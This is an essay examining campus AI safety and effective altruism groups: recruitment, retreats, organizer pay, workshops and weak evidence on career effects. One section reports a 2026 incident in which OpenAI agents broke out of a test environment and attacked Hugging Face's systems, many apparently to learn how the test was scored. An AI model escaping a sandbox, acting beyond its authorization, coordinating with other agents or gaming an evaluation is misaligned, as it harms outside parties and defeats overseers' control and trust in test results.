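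The paper is also less independent of the Post's article than a reader might think. Tiku introduced Shazeda Ahmed only as a Princeton researcher, which is normal in journalism. But in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed described the Post's reporting on campus groups as "partially inspired by our work". The article and the paper should therefore not count as two separate investigations that reached the same conclusion.

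Ahmed said on the podcast that people in the community posted research without peer review and quickly built on one another's work because they thought the problem was urgent. She described most of those she had interviewed as "very earnest" and said that not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists. She wanted the field's best-known figures to say publicly what would be lost if they were wrong, and she included people's careers among the possible losses. For students, this is probably the most useful question raised in the dispute, because a 20-year-old who has taken only the classes an organizer recommended may have nothing to fall back on, unlike an established researcher who changes subject at 45.

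Shazeda Ahmed called the result an "epistemic monoculture" in a May 2025 talk at Santa Cruz, announced in the Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025). *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses the same worry and proposes a code of conduct. It would require researchers to publish their materials and disclose the results of deliberate attempts to make their systems fail, so that outsiders could check their claims. The code might improve the papers that students read, but it would do little for a reading group in which everyone already agrees.

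People inside the movement had noticed the problem on campus. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the EA Forum about the clubs, retreats and workshops of 2022 and 2023, warns that organizers who want people to contribute have an incentive not to worry much about whether their arguments are solid. Many organizers were not experts in AI safety or machine learning. Participants might skim the readings, notice that they were confused and still go home believing the conclusions. The post also raises the possibility that people can do useful work without understanding for themselves why AI safety matters. That may be true of an engineer with a well-defined task, but a conclusion someone doesn't understand is a poor basis for choosing a career.

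Stephen Luby, who taught the extinction class with Edwards, told Tiku that nobody needed to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns about AI. Luby was a professor of medicine who did not need a career in AI safety, so his opinion is slight evidence that the argument could persuade people outside the forums. Mukobi said he understood why some people found the movement cultish. He did not seem to want to exclude academics, at least in the long run. He complained that Stanford lagged behind Berkeley, where younger professors were researching alignment, and wanted Stanford to become a hub for the subject.

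Edwards still ranked climate change above rogue AI, but ChatGPT and the models that followed it had convinced him that there should be room to think about AI safety. He was pleased to report that a postdoctoral fellow, rather than students or outside experts, would teach Stanford's new alignment course. The criticism continued after that course ended. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, leaving behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths.

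### From 2023 to 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which makes "purely hypothetical" harder to defend. METR's investigation that August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* quotes Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, as saying that the danger was "no longer theoretical". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), claims in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that events now match what his colleagues predicted many years ago. They have a point, because AI systems have now pursued a goal by means that nobody authorized and have worked together to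 attack an outside company. OpenAI also says it took about a week after the attack to find that its agents were probably responsible, which weakens Edwards's reassurance about humans in the loop. But Tiku was writing about AI that destroys mankind, and the incident does not show that AI systems could do that or that people could not stop them. Even if the danger is real, the incident does not show that student groups were a good way to prepare for it.

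By then the idea that donors had bought concern about AI had also become a political argument. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed American distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), he relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk, including university labs. Sacks also cited polls in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for this gap to show what effect the grants had. Sacks's $1 billion figure, like Tiku's half billion, is also too broad to show how much anyone spent on students.

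One of the better answers came from Matthew Adelstein, a 21-year-old student who writes about EA. He told Roytburg that most people feared cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers the billionaires talked about, and added that "the fact that some wealthy people agree" that a risk is serious is no argument against it. If he is right about public opinion, his answer also slightly weakens Gebru's argument, because people are evidently still discussing present harms. Gebru and Sacks want opposite things in any case, since she wants remedies for the damage AI does now and he has long argued against regulating it.

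Sacks left his post as AI czar in May 2026 but remained an adviser. That September, he complained in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". A White House memo later accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families". Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports EA student groups. He replies in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that the movement's ideas are so strange that people can misread them in good faith, and that the movement could explain them better.

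Two conservative student papers have made similar attacks. The Stanford Review's investigation is mostly about lobbying groups, politicians and AI company staff, and connects them largely through past jobs and donations. The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* is more relevant because it concerns campus recruitment. It alleges that the Centre for Effective Altruism pays recent graduates to attend classes, pass themselves off as undergraduates and win converts. It fairly points out that a paid adult recruiting 18-year-olds is different from a student running a club. But the phrases it quotes from the job advertisement ask for sales skills, namely rapport and a feel for which message will attract people, and do not establish that anyone lied about being a student. The article is also about EA groups, not Harvard's AI safety group.

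Students who took part in these programs make a more convincing case. In *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), an article in the University of Pennsylvania's 34th Street Magazine, Crystal Lin recalls that the Centre for Effective Altruism gave her EA club at the University of Toronto "a bunch of grant money" and mentors whom she found "proselytize-y". The club was supposed to introduce students to ideas, but she found it hard to do this without implying that they should choose careers to match. She still thought EA was interesting, but she resigned as co-president because she did not enjoy "how instrumental I felt".

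Samuel Ratnam, who now does alignment research, told the magazine that the worksheets in a high school program funded by Coefficient Giving felt as if they "indoctrinate you into an ideology". He later went back as a facilitator and tried to persuade others. His description is more credible because he accepts the program's conclusions and has no obvious reason to embarrass it.

Hazem Hassan, the president of Penn's EA club, does not really dispute Lin's account of the purpose. He told 34th Street Magazine that the EA case for leading a club is multiplying your impact by convincing others, though he also hoped his club would be a place to have fun. His history does not fit the story of a club recruiting a student with money. He discovered EA in high school, and when he joined the club's Slack channel after arriving at Penn, he found nobody there. The previous organizers had graduated or taken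 leave to work on AI safety.

The funder's staff are open about recruitment too. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post by someone at Coefficient Giving, describes the team's remit as roughly to increase the talent aimed at preventing global catastrophes. It lists university groups among the projects the team has funded and argues that this kind of work has been extremely effective. Open Philanthropy did not deny that purpose in 2023 either. Its reply to Tiku was mostly about the size of the budgets and whether the subject deserved students' attention.

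The newest accusation is that donors are paying for student protest. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* describes Irreplaceable, a campaign that launched on August 28, 2026, and began recruiting student leaders for October walkouts at more than 100 colleges. It was offering organizers $2,000 a week to coordinate about a dozen campuses each. One of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that effective altruist donors have funded. A skeptic called the campaign astroturfing, a paid effort presented as a grassroots one. That suspicion is reasonable because Irreplaceable has not named its donors, but Protos does not establish who is paying or connect the walkouts to any campus AI safety group.

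## Retreats and the resignation of a Columbia student president

Dave Banerjee resigned as president of Columbia Effective Altruism in 2023 and left the movement. He explained why in *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, which he posted on the EA Forum on August 4, about a month after Tiku's article in the Post, which mostly examined what donors wanted from students. Banerjee wrote about his experience as one of those students and how he had treated later students.

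His club was an EA group, not an AI safety group. Columbia EA says its courses aim to "empower students to go on to change the world", without naming a cause. Banerjee complained that the club offered to help students work out how to do the most good, but kept producing people who believed the answer was AI. He accepted that AI safety might be the most important problem, but he thought most students who said so had not reached that conclusion themselves.

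### From freshman to president

Banerjee first heard about the club as a freshman, along with a rumor that it was a cult. A friend taking its introductory course, the Arete Fellowship, told him each week what he was learning, and Banerjee signed up in the spring. He loved it. When he asked the organizers how to get more involved, they suggested a conference in San Francisco and a retreat for people who build longtermist groups. He was accepted to both, and he flew out at someone else's expense three months after getting involved.

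He enjoyed the conference, where he had about 30 one-to-one conversations, but he felt lost at the retreat. People kept bringing up strange ideas he knew nothing about, and he nodded and occasionally said "that makes sense". After each conversation he reminded himself not to change his mind too much. But almost everyone told him AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home a longtermist who put AI safety first.

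He became president shortly afterwards. Several months later, after rereading some well-known criticisms of EA, he decided that he had been "duped". He therefore probably spent the first part of his year as president passing on a conclusion he later rejected.

Banerjee admitted that his tone was more aggressive than he had first intended. He knew about other clubs only from conversations with organizers, mostly at selective American universities.

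### How a retreat could change someone's mind

Banerjee's argument about retreats has four steps:

1. A retreat takes newcomers somewhere unfamiliar. Disagreeing with an organizer or speaker draws attention to them, so they keep their doubts to themselves.
2. The people around them make confident claims about subjects the newcomers don't know.
3. Newcomers have no time to check. The days are full and they have come to meet people, so they can hardly sit in their rooms reading counterarguments.
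4. Agreement wins approval. Someone who puts AI safety first doesn't have to give reasons, while someone who doubts it has to explain why.

He concluded that newcomers come to trust the people around them and go home more certain than the arguments justify. In his view, reading up afterwards helps less than it should because by then they have to talk themselves out of something they already believe. He wrote that retreats disable people's "epistemic immune system", meaning their normal resistance to claims they can't assess.

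The argument holds even if the claims are true, because a student would have come to believe false ones just as easily.

Readers disputed the part about approval. Some remembered senior people in the movement pressing them for reasons, even when everyone agreed. One thought it was group leaders and other students who let weak reasoning pass, as long as it led to concern about AI risk. If so, a student might not face hard questions until they met people well outside their own club.

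Banerjee's post also gives a counterexample, a retreat he held as president for students from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania who were taking the introductory course or had just finished it. He thought the social side went well, but he did not convince any of the participants to take EA seriously, and he felt that he had failed. An unfamiliar place and a full schedule evidently don't convert people by themselves. In San Francisco he had been a newcomer among people who were nearly all convinced already, which was probably the biggest difference. That suggests the ratio of believers to beginners matters more than the retreat's format.

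A reader who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, recognized the retreats' intensity from its workshops, which had deliberately used it to make people receptive to new ways of thinking. Many of the staff were convinced that humanity needed to reduce existential risk, but the reader had never heard them tell participants how to apply the techniques to AI. After learning that student retreats used the same atmosphere to promote a cause, the reader was much less willing to support university programs as they stood.

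The head of the university groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) replied and apologized for Banerjee's experience, since he had attended a CEA event. She disagreed that retreats work mainly by lowering people's defenses. She said they give students time to think about big ideas, which ordinary weeks don't, and let them meet people who have acted on those ideas. She had often felt out of place at her own first retreats but still found them hugely valuable. She had also appreciated going home to another community where people would push back. This is a good partial answer to Banerjee, because a student with skeptical friends may hear the objections within a week, but it doesn't help a freshman whose friends are all in the club.

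### Who is left after eight weeks

Banerjee's second argument is about the eight-week introductory course, which he described in terms he admitted were exaggerated. In his account, students first learn that they can do a lot of good, that some charities are far better than others, and that animals matter. Then they hear that the world might end, that future people count, and that AI could kill everyone. In the seventh week the facilitator asks what they think, and lectures anyone who criticizes EA. In the eighth they find out which conferences and retreats to apply for.

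He thought most of the people who stayed afterwards had accepted the arguments in the middle weeks on existential risk, longtermism and AI. Those who liked the material on charity and animals but rejected the rest might wrongly decide that EA had no place for them. Repeated each year, this would turn the club into what he called a "factory" for people worried about existential risk.

This could happen in two ways, and Banerjee's account includes both. The course might persuade students who arrived with other priorities, or it might persuade almost nobody while the students who disagree leave. Suppose 20 students start the course and 8 already lean toward worrying about AI. If 6 of those 8 stay, but only 3 of the other 12, the share who lean that way rises from 40 percent to two-thirds without anyone changing their mind. An outsider would think the course had converted people.

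Banerjee gave one real example, from a course he led. In the last week, he asked his five participants to name the world's most pressing problem. Two said global health, two said AI safety and one said climate change. He urged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three. If only those two stayed involved, his actions after the course ended would have turned a group in which a minority favored AI safety into one in which everyone did.

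Banerjee counted the answers as a warning sign because neither of the two students who chose AI safety had any background in AI. Readers reasonably objected that two out of five is poor evidence of groupthink, and that nobody demands a degree in climate science from a student who puts climate change first. One suggested a better test: whether students could explain their reasons in their own words or just repeated phrases they had heard. Banerjee reported neither this nor what the five had believed in the first week, and without both, nobody can say whether the course persuaded the two.

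Banerjee suspected that he overestimated how much facilitators influence people. He thought most of those who became deeply involved already held views close to EA's when they arrived. This caveat weakens the charge that the club manipulated its members, but it supports the charge that the club drove other people away. Every highly engaged member he knew had settled on AI safety, except some who were already committed to animal welfare and some with a strong background in biology. These exceptions are consistent with his suspicion.

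In 2020, a facilitator in Cyprus decided against starting a group there for fear that the members would all drift toward one cause. They instead led CEA's online course, where participants had no club to join and nobody to impress. Some participants went on to work on AI safety, others worked on climate change or pandemics, and some founded charities. A CEA employee who worked on the online program likewise guessed that much of the problem came from how people treated one another, more than from the readings. That is plausible, but people who sign up for an online course may differ from those who join a campus club, and neither person gave figures.

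Since at least 2022, critics inside the movement had worried about who was leaving. That year, someone who had avoided their university's EA group described on the EA Forum how they and several friends had lost interest. One friend raised objections in the first session of an introductory course. The organizers thanked him, gave no satisfying answer and then built on the claims he had disputed. Another liked the ideas and later took a job the movement recommends, but never joined because it seemed impossible to be only partly involved.

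This critic thought the clubs were losing the people EA said it was short of. A survey of the movement's leaders had ranked policy experts, managers, founders and people good at setting priorities above technical AI experts. Such people tend to argue back, and they dislike hearing a recruiter read from a script or learning that organizers have recorded a private chat in a contacts database. Funders could easily count highly engaged members but not the people who left. The critic suggested offering pizza to students who had quit the course in exchange for hearing why.

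An organizer in Cambridge, England, agreed and reported that at a fair for new students, organizers at a stall just past the EA table overheard about ten groups of three discussing whether EA was a cult. That was 1 or 2 percent of the roughly 2,000 to 3,000 people who had walked by, but the true share was probably higher because the organizers could hear only people who spoke up nearby. Another reader didn't want the movement to change its methods because of a few sarcastic teenagers.

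### Banerjee's case against paying organizers

Banerjee received what he called "an outrageous amount of money" for running the club, though he did not give the figure. He thought the pay did little good, since it had not made him take the job more seriously and he doubted that it led other organizers to work many more hours. Most of the organizers he knew came from wealthy families. Other students ran their clubs without pay, and he was sure the campus newspaper would run a hostile article if it learned what he earned.

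He proposed paying only organizers who needed the money. Failing that, if Open Philanthropy's exit survey showed that pay helped somewhat, he would cut it to something like $15 an hour, a number he admitted making up. That is about a third less than the lowest rate the foundation quoted for American undergraduates in 2022. If the survey showed little or no effect, he would end the payments. The foundation later stopped paying undergraduate organizers.

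One organizer's experience was the opposite of Banerjee's. Before being paid, they enjoyed the work but felt guilty about the time it took. Once paid, they at least doubled their hours and became better organized. Even if Banerjee is right about himself, he could be wrong about students who would otherwise need another job, which is a good reason to prefer his need-based proposal to the flat cut.

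Another reader suggested that organizers who expect more money for promoting AI safety than for promoting EA in general may emphasize it, then gradually come to believe in it so that they don't feel like hypocrites. Banerjee had not directly connected pay to belief. A student who had left a different EA group was "quite certain" of being able to get CEA funding by pretending to prioritize AI safety, but hadn't tried. The CEA team leader, however, said one of her team's most common reasons for turning down a group was that its organizers agreed with EA ideas without understanding them or the main arguments on each side. Banerjee had described the same weakness, and the team leader said her interviewers tested for it by raising counterarguments.

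### A separate movement for AI safety

The most influential person to answer Banerjee was William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. In his reply to *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, he wrote that he too had felt social pressure to hold certain beliefs, including that the risk from AI was high. He worried that he would think differently if he had spent his time among different people. He thought local groups could make this worse, because it is easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. He added that many of the movement's core researchers were less certain than newcomers supposed, and that most of those at the Global Priorities Institute, a research center at Oxford, were "pretty sceptical" that AI threatened human existence.

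MacAskill proposed that AI safety should have its own movement, separate from EA. Campaigns for global health and farm animals had existed independently of EA, while work on AI safety had largely grown up inside it. With separate institutions, EA could go back to asking how to do the most good and considering several answers. Although he wanted more money spent on AI safety, he feared that without this separation it would "end up eating EA".

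Mukobi and Davies had already split their groups from EA to help with recruiting, whereas MacAskill wanted to protect EA from its most successful cause.

Some readers disliked the idea. One had come to AI safety through EA's principles and thought it would be wrong to push such people out of the movement. Another feared that a split would leave even less disagreement within each side. A third wondered whether AI safety needed a movement at all, since most people in global health simply do their jobs.

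A separate club can at least talk mostly about AI without misleading anyone. Another reader of Banerjee's post made nearly this point, writing that he mainly criticized groups that claim to help members find their own path and then steer them toward approved conclusions. Funders could still support AI groups that made no such claim.

But changing the club's name does nothing about retreats where confident people surround a beginner who has no time to read. The change also removes the weeks in which students compare causes. Someone who takes Harvard's technical course may learn a lot about neural networks without anyone asking whether malaria or factory farming deserves their career more. Most university clubs don't ask that either, and nobody expects them to. But AI safety groups ask members to choose careers because the problem is so important, which implies a comparison with other problems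 even when nobody discusses them.

How much students lose depends on how seriously their group compared causes before. If Banerjee described Columbia accurately, its course compared causes mostly in name, and an openly AI-focused club would have been more honest. The loss could be larger elsewhere. An organizer at the University of Waterloo in Canada said the EA group there ran no introductory course and paid nobody. Its members built a cheap air purifier and a website that advises people on donations, among other projects, and the group had spent grant money on an AI governance hackathon. The organizer thought Banerjee should have called his post "Columbia EA Needs Fixing".

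*AI safety field building vs EA CB* argues for separate groups, citing universities that had both kinds. The AI safety groups there drew more engagement, including more from people with relevant skills. The post calls this "experimental data", but students chose their own clubs, and a club about AI naturally attracts people who know about AI. The result shows that separate groups recruit well for the field, but not that their members reason better.

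MacAskill's later essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* reports that AI safety groups are often displacing EA groups on campus. That is worse than the division he had proposed, because a student who wants to compare causes may find no club that does so. By then he no longer wanted EA to stand apart from AI and, according to *Variously Effective Altruism*, argued that it should take on the mission of making the transition to a world with artificial general intelligence go well.

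Keeping the EA name doesn't guarantee a comparison either. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a recent EA retreat where almost everything covered technical AI safety or AI policy, apart from one short talk on donating part of one's salary. Most of the audience for that talk nodded politely, and a few people were mildly offended. In earlier years, the writer would have expected them to argue about which charities worked best.

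### The Global Challenges Project

Banerjee sent his keenest members to events such as the Global Challenges Project's three-day residential workshops, where students from many universities discuss catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology.

The workshops used to be more openly tied to EA. An announcement for one in Berkeley over a Thanksgiving break invited students "interested in effective altruism" to think seriously about existential risk. According to the Global Challenges Project, it was free and travel support was available. By 2025, the advertisements addressed students who wanted to do good with their careers. Global Challenges Project's *AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop* lists a $35 ticket for an event in Oxford. The ticket includes all meals and lodging, and travel support is available for some people who couldn't otherwise come, so someone other than the attendees clearly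 pays most of the cost.

Each workshop takes 20 to 35 students, who apply several weeks in advance. The Global Challenges Project planned six workshops for 2025, in Boston, Oxford and Berkeley, with 120 to 210 places in total. Its *October Workshop* describes a weekend of expert-led sessions and discussions on the risks, time with other students, and information about careers working on the problem.

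Kairos took over the workshops after the project's leaders left for other jobs. When it announced the change, it expected to hold the next one in March or April 2026. It said a workshop cost about as much per participant as SPAR, its remote research program, and had an effect on participants "within an order of magnitude" of SPAR's. That estimate is loose enough that a workshop could do a tenth as much good for the same money. Kairos did not publish the cost or say who had funded the earlier workshops. It now pays for the workshops out of its Coefficient Giving grant.

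Kairos quickly came to think more highly of workshops. Later in 2026, it called short in-person workshops the best method it knew for getting people who had already heard about AI safety "to finally make the pivot into full-time work". It expected to hold six between June and November, for about 30 people each. It was also building a team to run more kinds of workshops, including some for mid-career people.

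Kairos and Banerjee both think a few intense days among committed people at these events can move someone to act when months of reading have not. Kairos counts that as success because it judges its programs largely by whether participants go on to work in the field. Banerjee would want to know whether participants could have explained why they chose that work, which can't be learned from the fact that they took a job.

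His objection is weaker for the people Kairos now has in mind. A student who has spent a term in a reading group has had time to look up counterarguments, and may need only encouragement or an introduction. Beginners have not had that time, and Kairos had also praised the workshops as an entry point, especially for people without a technical background. Organizers could reduce the problem with little effort by sending out the best skeptical reading a few weeks ahead and inviting a speaker who disagrees. Kairos expects at least some argument, since its advertisement for someone to run the workshops asked for enough knowledge to "field questions from sharp participants".

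In *Apply for Global Challenges Project’s fall workshop in Boston by Sep 8*, a Williams College student recalls a much happier experience than Banerjee's. The student went with three others from Williams and describes a weekend of fascinating conversations. Four experts presented their research and then stayed for hours to talk with participants, which Banerjee's description of a bombardment leaves out. One reader of Banerjee's post, however, said his description of retreats matched their own experience "almost disconcertingly", and that they had thought they were the only one.

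The Williams student wrote to encourage others to apply, and described the people and the planning but no change of mind. Banerjee might have written something similar in his first weeks back from San Francisco, since his doubts took months to develop. Regrets like his would not show up in a survey taken on the last day of a workshop.

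## Whether the groups change students' careers

Funders and critics both assume that the groups change students' careers. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* includes "increasing the number of careers devoted to these problems" in the purpose of its grants. When Open Philanthropy handed the AI safety groups over to Kairos in 2025, it still called student groups' work "extremely impactful". The Post's description of donors recruiting an army of students depends on the same assumption, because students who would have entered the field anyway were not recruited into it.

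Zabel's case for paying organizers well relied partly on a survey of people already working in the field. The survey is fairly good evidence that student groups mattered to some of them, but much weaker evidence of how many would have done something else without the groups.

### A survey of people who stayed

Between September and November 2020, Zabel and her colleague Eli Rose surveyed people who did, or hoped to do, work that Open Philanthropy's longtermist staff considered a priority. They asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people with especially promising careers. The guideline was that an adviser should prefer keeping the person in the field to a $150,000 donation to the adviser's second-favorite organization. According to Rose, 217 of the 242 people invited filled out the survey. Respondents could each claim $200 for the survey, which probably took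 about three hours.

Rose says in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey respondents are mostly success stories. Someone who joined a student group, disliked it and became a lawyer had almost no chance of being invited. On average, respondents had first heard of effective altruism (EA) or related ideas at 20 and thought 16 would have been the best age. That preference may reflect who was surveyed, since people who are happy with where they ended up may well wish they had started sooner, and anyone who regretted starting was probably not included.

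Respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy could see who had written each answer. Rose (2021) reports in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* that 61 percent of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and that respondents were much more involved in EA than people who took a broader EA survey that year.

The dates matter even more for AI safety groups. Rose thinks most of the influences in the survey date from 2015 to 2018, several years before the Harvard and Stanford AI safety groups began. Nearly all of the 66 groups that respondents mentioned were EA groups, though a few dealt with a single topic such as AI safety. Funders who cite the survey to support today's AI safety groups are assuming that these groups work about as well as the older EA groups did.

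### What 4 or 5 percent means

Zabel and Rose gave respondents a list of 34 influences, including organizations, books, blogs and local groups, and asked how each had affected their positive impact on the world. Respondents could choose "helped a lot" for at most three influences. Rose counted "slightly helped" as 1 point, "helped" as 3 and "helped a lot" as 10, and subtracted points on the same scale for influences that had hindered them. Each influence's share of the credit was its points divided by the total for all influences, including any that respondents had written in.

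Bergal and Zabel later reported that EA groups had received 6 to 7 percent of the credit given to all EA-related sources, with about two-thirds to three-quarters of that going to student groups. So student groups received about 4 to 5 percent of the total. Bergal and Zabel didn't name the survey, but Rose gives almost the same student share for the 2020 survey, so their figures very probably come from there.

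Student groups can get a small share of the total credit even though many respondents, according to Bergal and Zabel, named them as one of their top influences, because people spread their credit widely. Suppose someone says that three influences helped a lot, eight helped and six slightly helped, which adds up to 60 points. If their student group is one of the top three, it gets 10 of the 60, or about 17 percent. If a quarter of respondents answer like this, and the rest give out as many points but none to a student group, student groups get about 4 percent overall.

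No influence on the list received more than 10 percent, so 4 or 5 percent is a respectable share, though only of the credit given to EA-related influences. Earlier in the survey, Zabel and Rose asked an open question about what had most increased people's positive impact, and only 45 to 50 percent of the answers clearly had to do with EA ideas or people. The others included upbringing and temperament.

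When respondents had to think of influences for themselves, groups came first or tied for first with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. On the two measures based on a list of influences, they came fourth or seventh. In about a fifth of the 50 responses Rose checked closely, people chose a top influence from the list over one they had earlier put among the most important in their lives. Rose recommends giving the measures about equal weight and treating all of them with some suspicion.

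The student groups' share of the credit could be too low because one influence often leads to another. For example, most of the credit for the Centre for Effective Altruism went to its conferences, and student groups send people to conferences. Dave Banerjee, the former president of the Columbia club, changed his mind about AI on a trip to a conference that the club's organizers had suggested. If he had filled out such a survey, he might have given 10 points to the conference and 3 to the club, even though he probably wouldn't have gone without the club.

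But the share could also overstate what a group does for its ordinary members. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited, and some said that this was how the group had influenced them. Running a club for two years may well have changed someone's career, but that is little evidence of how a group affects a sophomore who comes to eight dinners. The founders were also presumably keen before they started.

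### Counting members and jobs

Centre for Effective Altruism (2020) describes a survey of 145 people from groups that had received ten of the Centre's major grants the year before. The Centre's staff judged that 86 of them had taken significant action based on a good understanding of EA ideas. The staff then rated how much they thought the group had changed what each of the 86 did, and put 64 in the weakest category.

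That leaves 22 people, or 15 percent of those surveyed, for whom the staff thought the group had made a moderate or strong difference. About three-quarters of the apparent successes looked weak once the staff considered what would have happened without the group. These ratings were guesses by an organization assessing its own grants, but it had no obvious motive to underestimate the groups' effect.

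The same report praises the organizer at Brown University, whose group went from no "highly engaged" members to 37 within a year. The organizer identified those members, and the count includes any who would have become just as engaged without her. The group may still have done very well, but the count isn't enough to show that.

According to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative's more recent announcement, a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks found that involvement in a university group was the most common influence on their careers. The announcement doesn't give the number of people surveyed, how they were chosen, the wording of the question or any percentages. The most common influence also may not be the largest. If every respondent thought a university group had helped slightly and a different mentor had helped each of them far more, the groups would be the most common influence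 but only a minor one.

In 2026 Kairos counted about 80 people who had gone on to full-time work at core AI safety organizations after taking part in its programs. Using all their past program data, its staff had an AI agent search for what participants were now doing, then checked each result by hand. They counted only people at organizations they considered committed to the mission in AI safety or policy. Kairos calls the number conservative, and it may well be, since such a search can miss someone with a common name or no public profile.

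The count of 80 covers all of Kairos's programs, including SPAR, not just student groups. Kairos doesn't break it down by program or give the total number of participants, so readers can't calculate a success rate. Kairos also doesn't compare participants with similar people who didn't take part.

Kairos gives reasons to think that a large fraction of the 80 got there mainly because of its work. Many had no contact with other AI safety programs, Kairos tends to meet people early, and it surveys participants before and after its programs. If someone went only through Kairos, no other program was responsible, but that person might still have found the field without Kairos by reading about it, taking a class or applying directly for a job.

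The before-and-after surveys have a similar weakness, because outside events can also change students' views during a program. Kairos says many people now trace their interest in AI safety to events such as the attack on Hugging Face or the release of Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. A student who became more worried about AI during those months might have done so in a different program or without one.

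Even when a program makes a difference, it may only bring a student's decision forward. If the student would have entered the field two years later anyway, the field gains two years of work rather than a whole career. Those two years might be worth a lot if the next few years matter most, as Kairos believes, but a funder who counted the student's entire career would exaggerate the effect.

### Which students start work in five to nine months

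Kairos's estimate of five to nine months covers only the people it considers most promising. It says these might be the top 10 percent in SPAR and the top 30 percent of organizers in Pathfinder, though it admits that it is hard to be precise. Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people for SPAR's latest round and supports just over 100 organizers a semester, so the estimate would cover perhaps 50 people in SPAR and 30 in Pathfinder.

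Those 30 people run clubs, so the estimate doesn't cover ordinary members, who make up most of the students in the groups. The Seeding Initiative likewise refers only to top talent when it says it is "not uncommon" to go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to 12 months.

It would also help to know when Kairos decided who was promising. If its staff chose people at the start and then timed them, the faster pace is a real finding about that group. But if they chose people partly because they had moved quickly, the selection itself would make the group look faster.

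### What would show an effect

The simplest test would compare applicants who were barely admitted with those who were barely rejected. Suppose a program scores its applicants and follows the 200 just above the admission line and the 200 just below it. Three years later, 30 of those admitted have jobs in AI safety, and so do 20 of those rejected. Since the two groups were nearly alike when they applied, the comparison suggests that the program accounts for about 10 of the 30 jobs. Counting all 30 placements as its effect would be an overestimate.

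Even a gap of 10 could easily be chance in groups of that size, so a program would need to combine several rounds. Rejected applicants might also join another program, which would make the first one look less useful than it was. The result would apply to borderline applicants, who are probably quite different from the top 10 percent that Kairos cares about most. A lottery among borderline applicants would make the comparison even fairer, because the two groups' scores would no longer differ.

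SPAR has enough applicants for such a study. A single campus group usually doesn't, but organizers at several universities could pool their results.

Comparing campuses is harder because clubs tend to start where students are already interested. Rose's data still allow a rough comparison. The Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard groups received 40 to 55 percent of the credit given to groups of every kind. But MIT supplied about twice as many respondents per undergraduate as Oxford or Cambridge. Yale's rate was close to MIT's, while Harvard's and Stanford's were close to Oxford's. Yet Rose thought MIT was one of the places where a group might have had much more impact than it did.

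The universities whose groups got the most credit did not produce the most respondents per student, which is a reason not to treat the credit as a measure of how many people the groups added to the field. But this is far from proving that the groups did nothing, because MIT's 7 percent of respondents is only about 15 people, MIT trains an unusual number of students in technical subjects, and the people Open Philanthropy's advisers knew may have come disproportionately from certain places.

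The Seeding Initiative could measure this better with little extra work. It presumably can't approach all 36 of its priority schools at once. If it chose at random which 18 to approach first, it could later compare how many students from each half entered the field. Choosing at random would keep it from starting with the schools whose students were already keen. The numbers would still be small for several years, and some schools in the second half would start groups on their own.

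Someone should also follow up with people who left, such as the students who dropped out of the Harvard and MIT introductory course in autumn 2022. Many of them should have graduated by now. Comparing their careers with those of the students who stayed would not cleanly measure the course's effect, since those who left had less interest or less time. But if many of them now work in AI safety, finishing the course matters less than organizers think. If several say the course put them off the subject for good, it did harm that Rose's survey could hardly have detected.

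Neither Rose's survey nor Kairos's count includes any of these comparisons. Kairos says it uses several methods to estimate what people would have done otherwise. It hopes that Talent Commons, a database it is piloting with other organizations, will become a way to track the impact of programs. That could work well if the database also kept records of rejected applicants. But people can opt out, and those who have lost interest in the field have the least reason to remain in the database.

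### The price of moving quickly

Kairos reports that many more people are making what it calls "highly risky lateral moves" into AI safety, including dropping out of university and leaving well-paid jobs to retrain. It gives no number for either group, and doesn't say how many of the students who left had taken a leave of absence and could return.

Whether leaving before graduation makes sense depends heavily on how soon the student expects AI to transform the world. For a student with two years left, finishing the degree uses half of the time that matters if only the next four years matter. If the student has 30 years in which to do useful work, it uses less than 7 percent, and the degree may make the rest more productive. A student who gets most of their forecasts from a club is therefore relying on the club for a major decision.

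The people Open Philanthropy thought most promising in 2020 generally had not left education early. In Rose's survey, 39 percent had a doctorate or were working on one. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and a long degree may now be a worse choice, but there is no similar record yet of how people who left early have fared.

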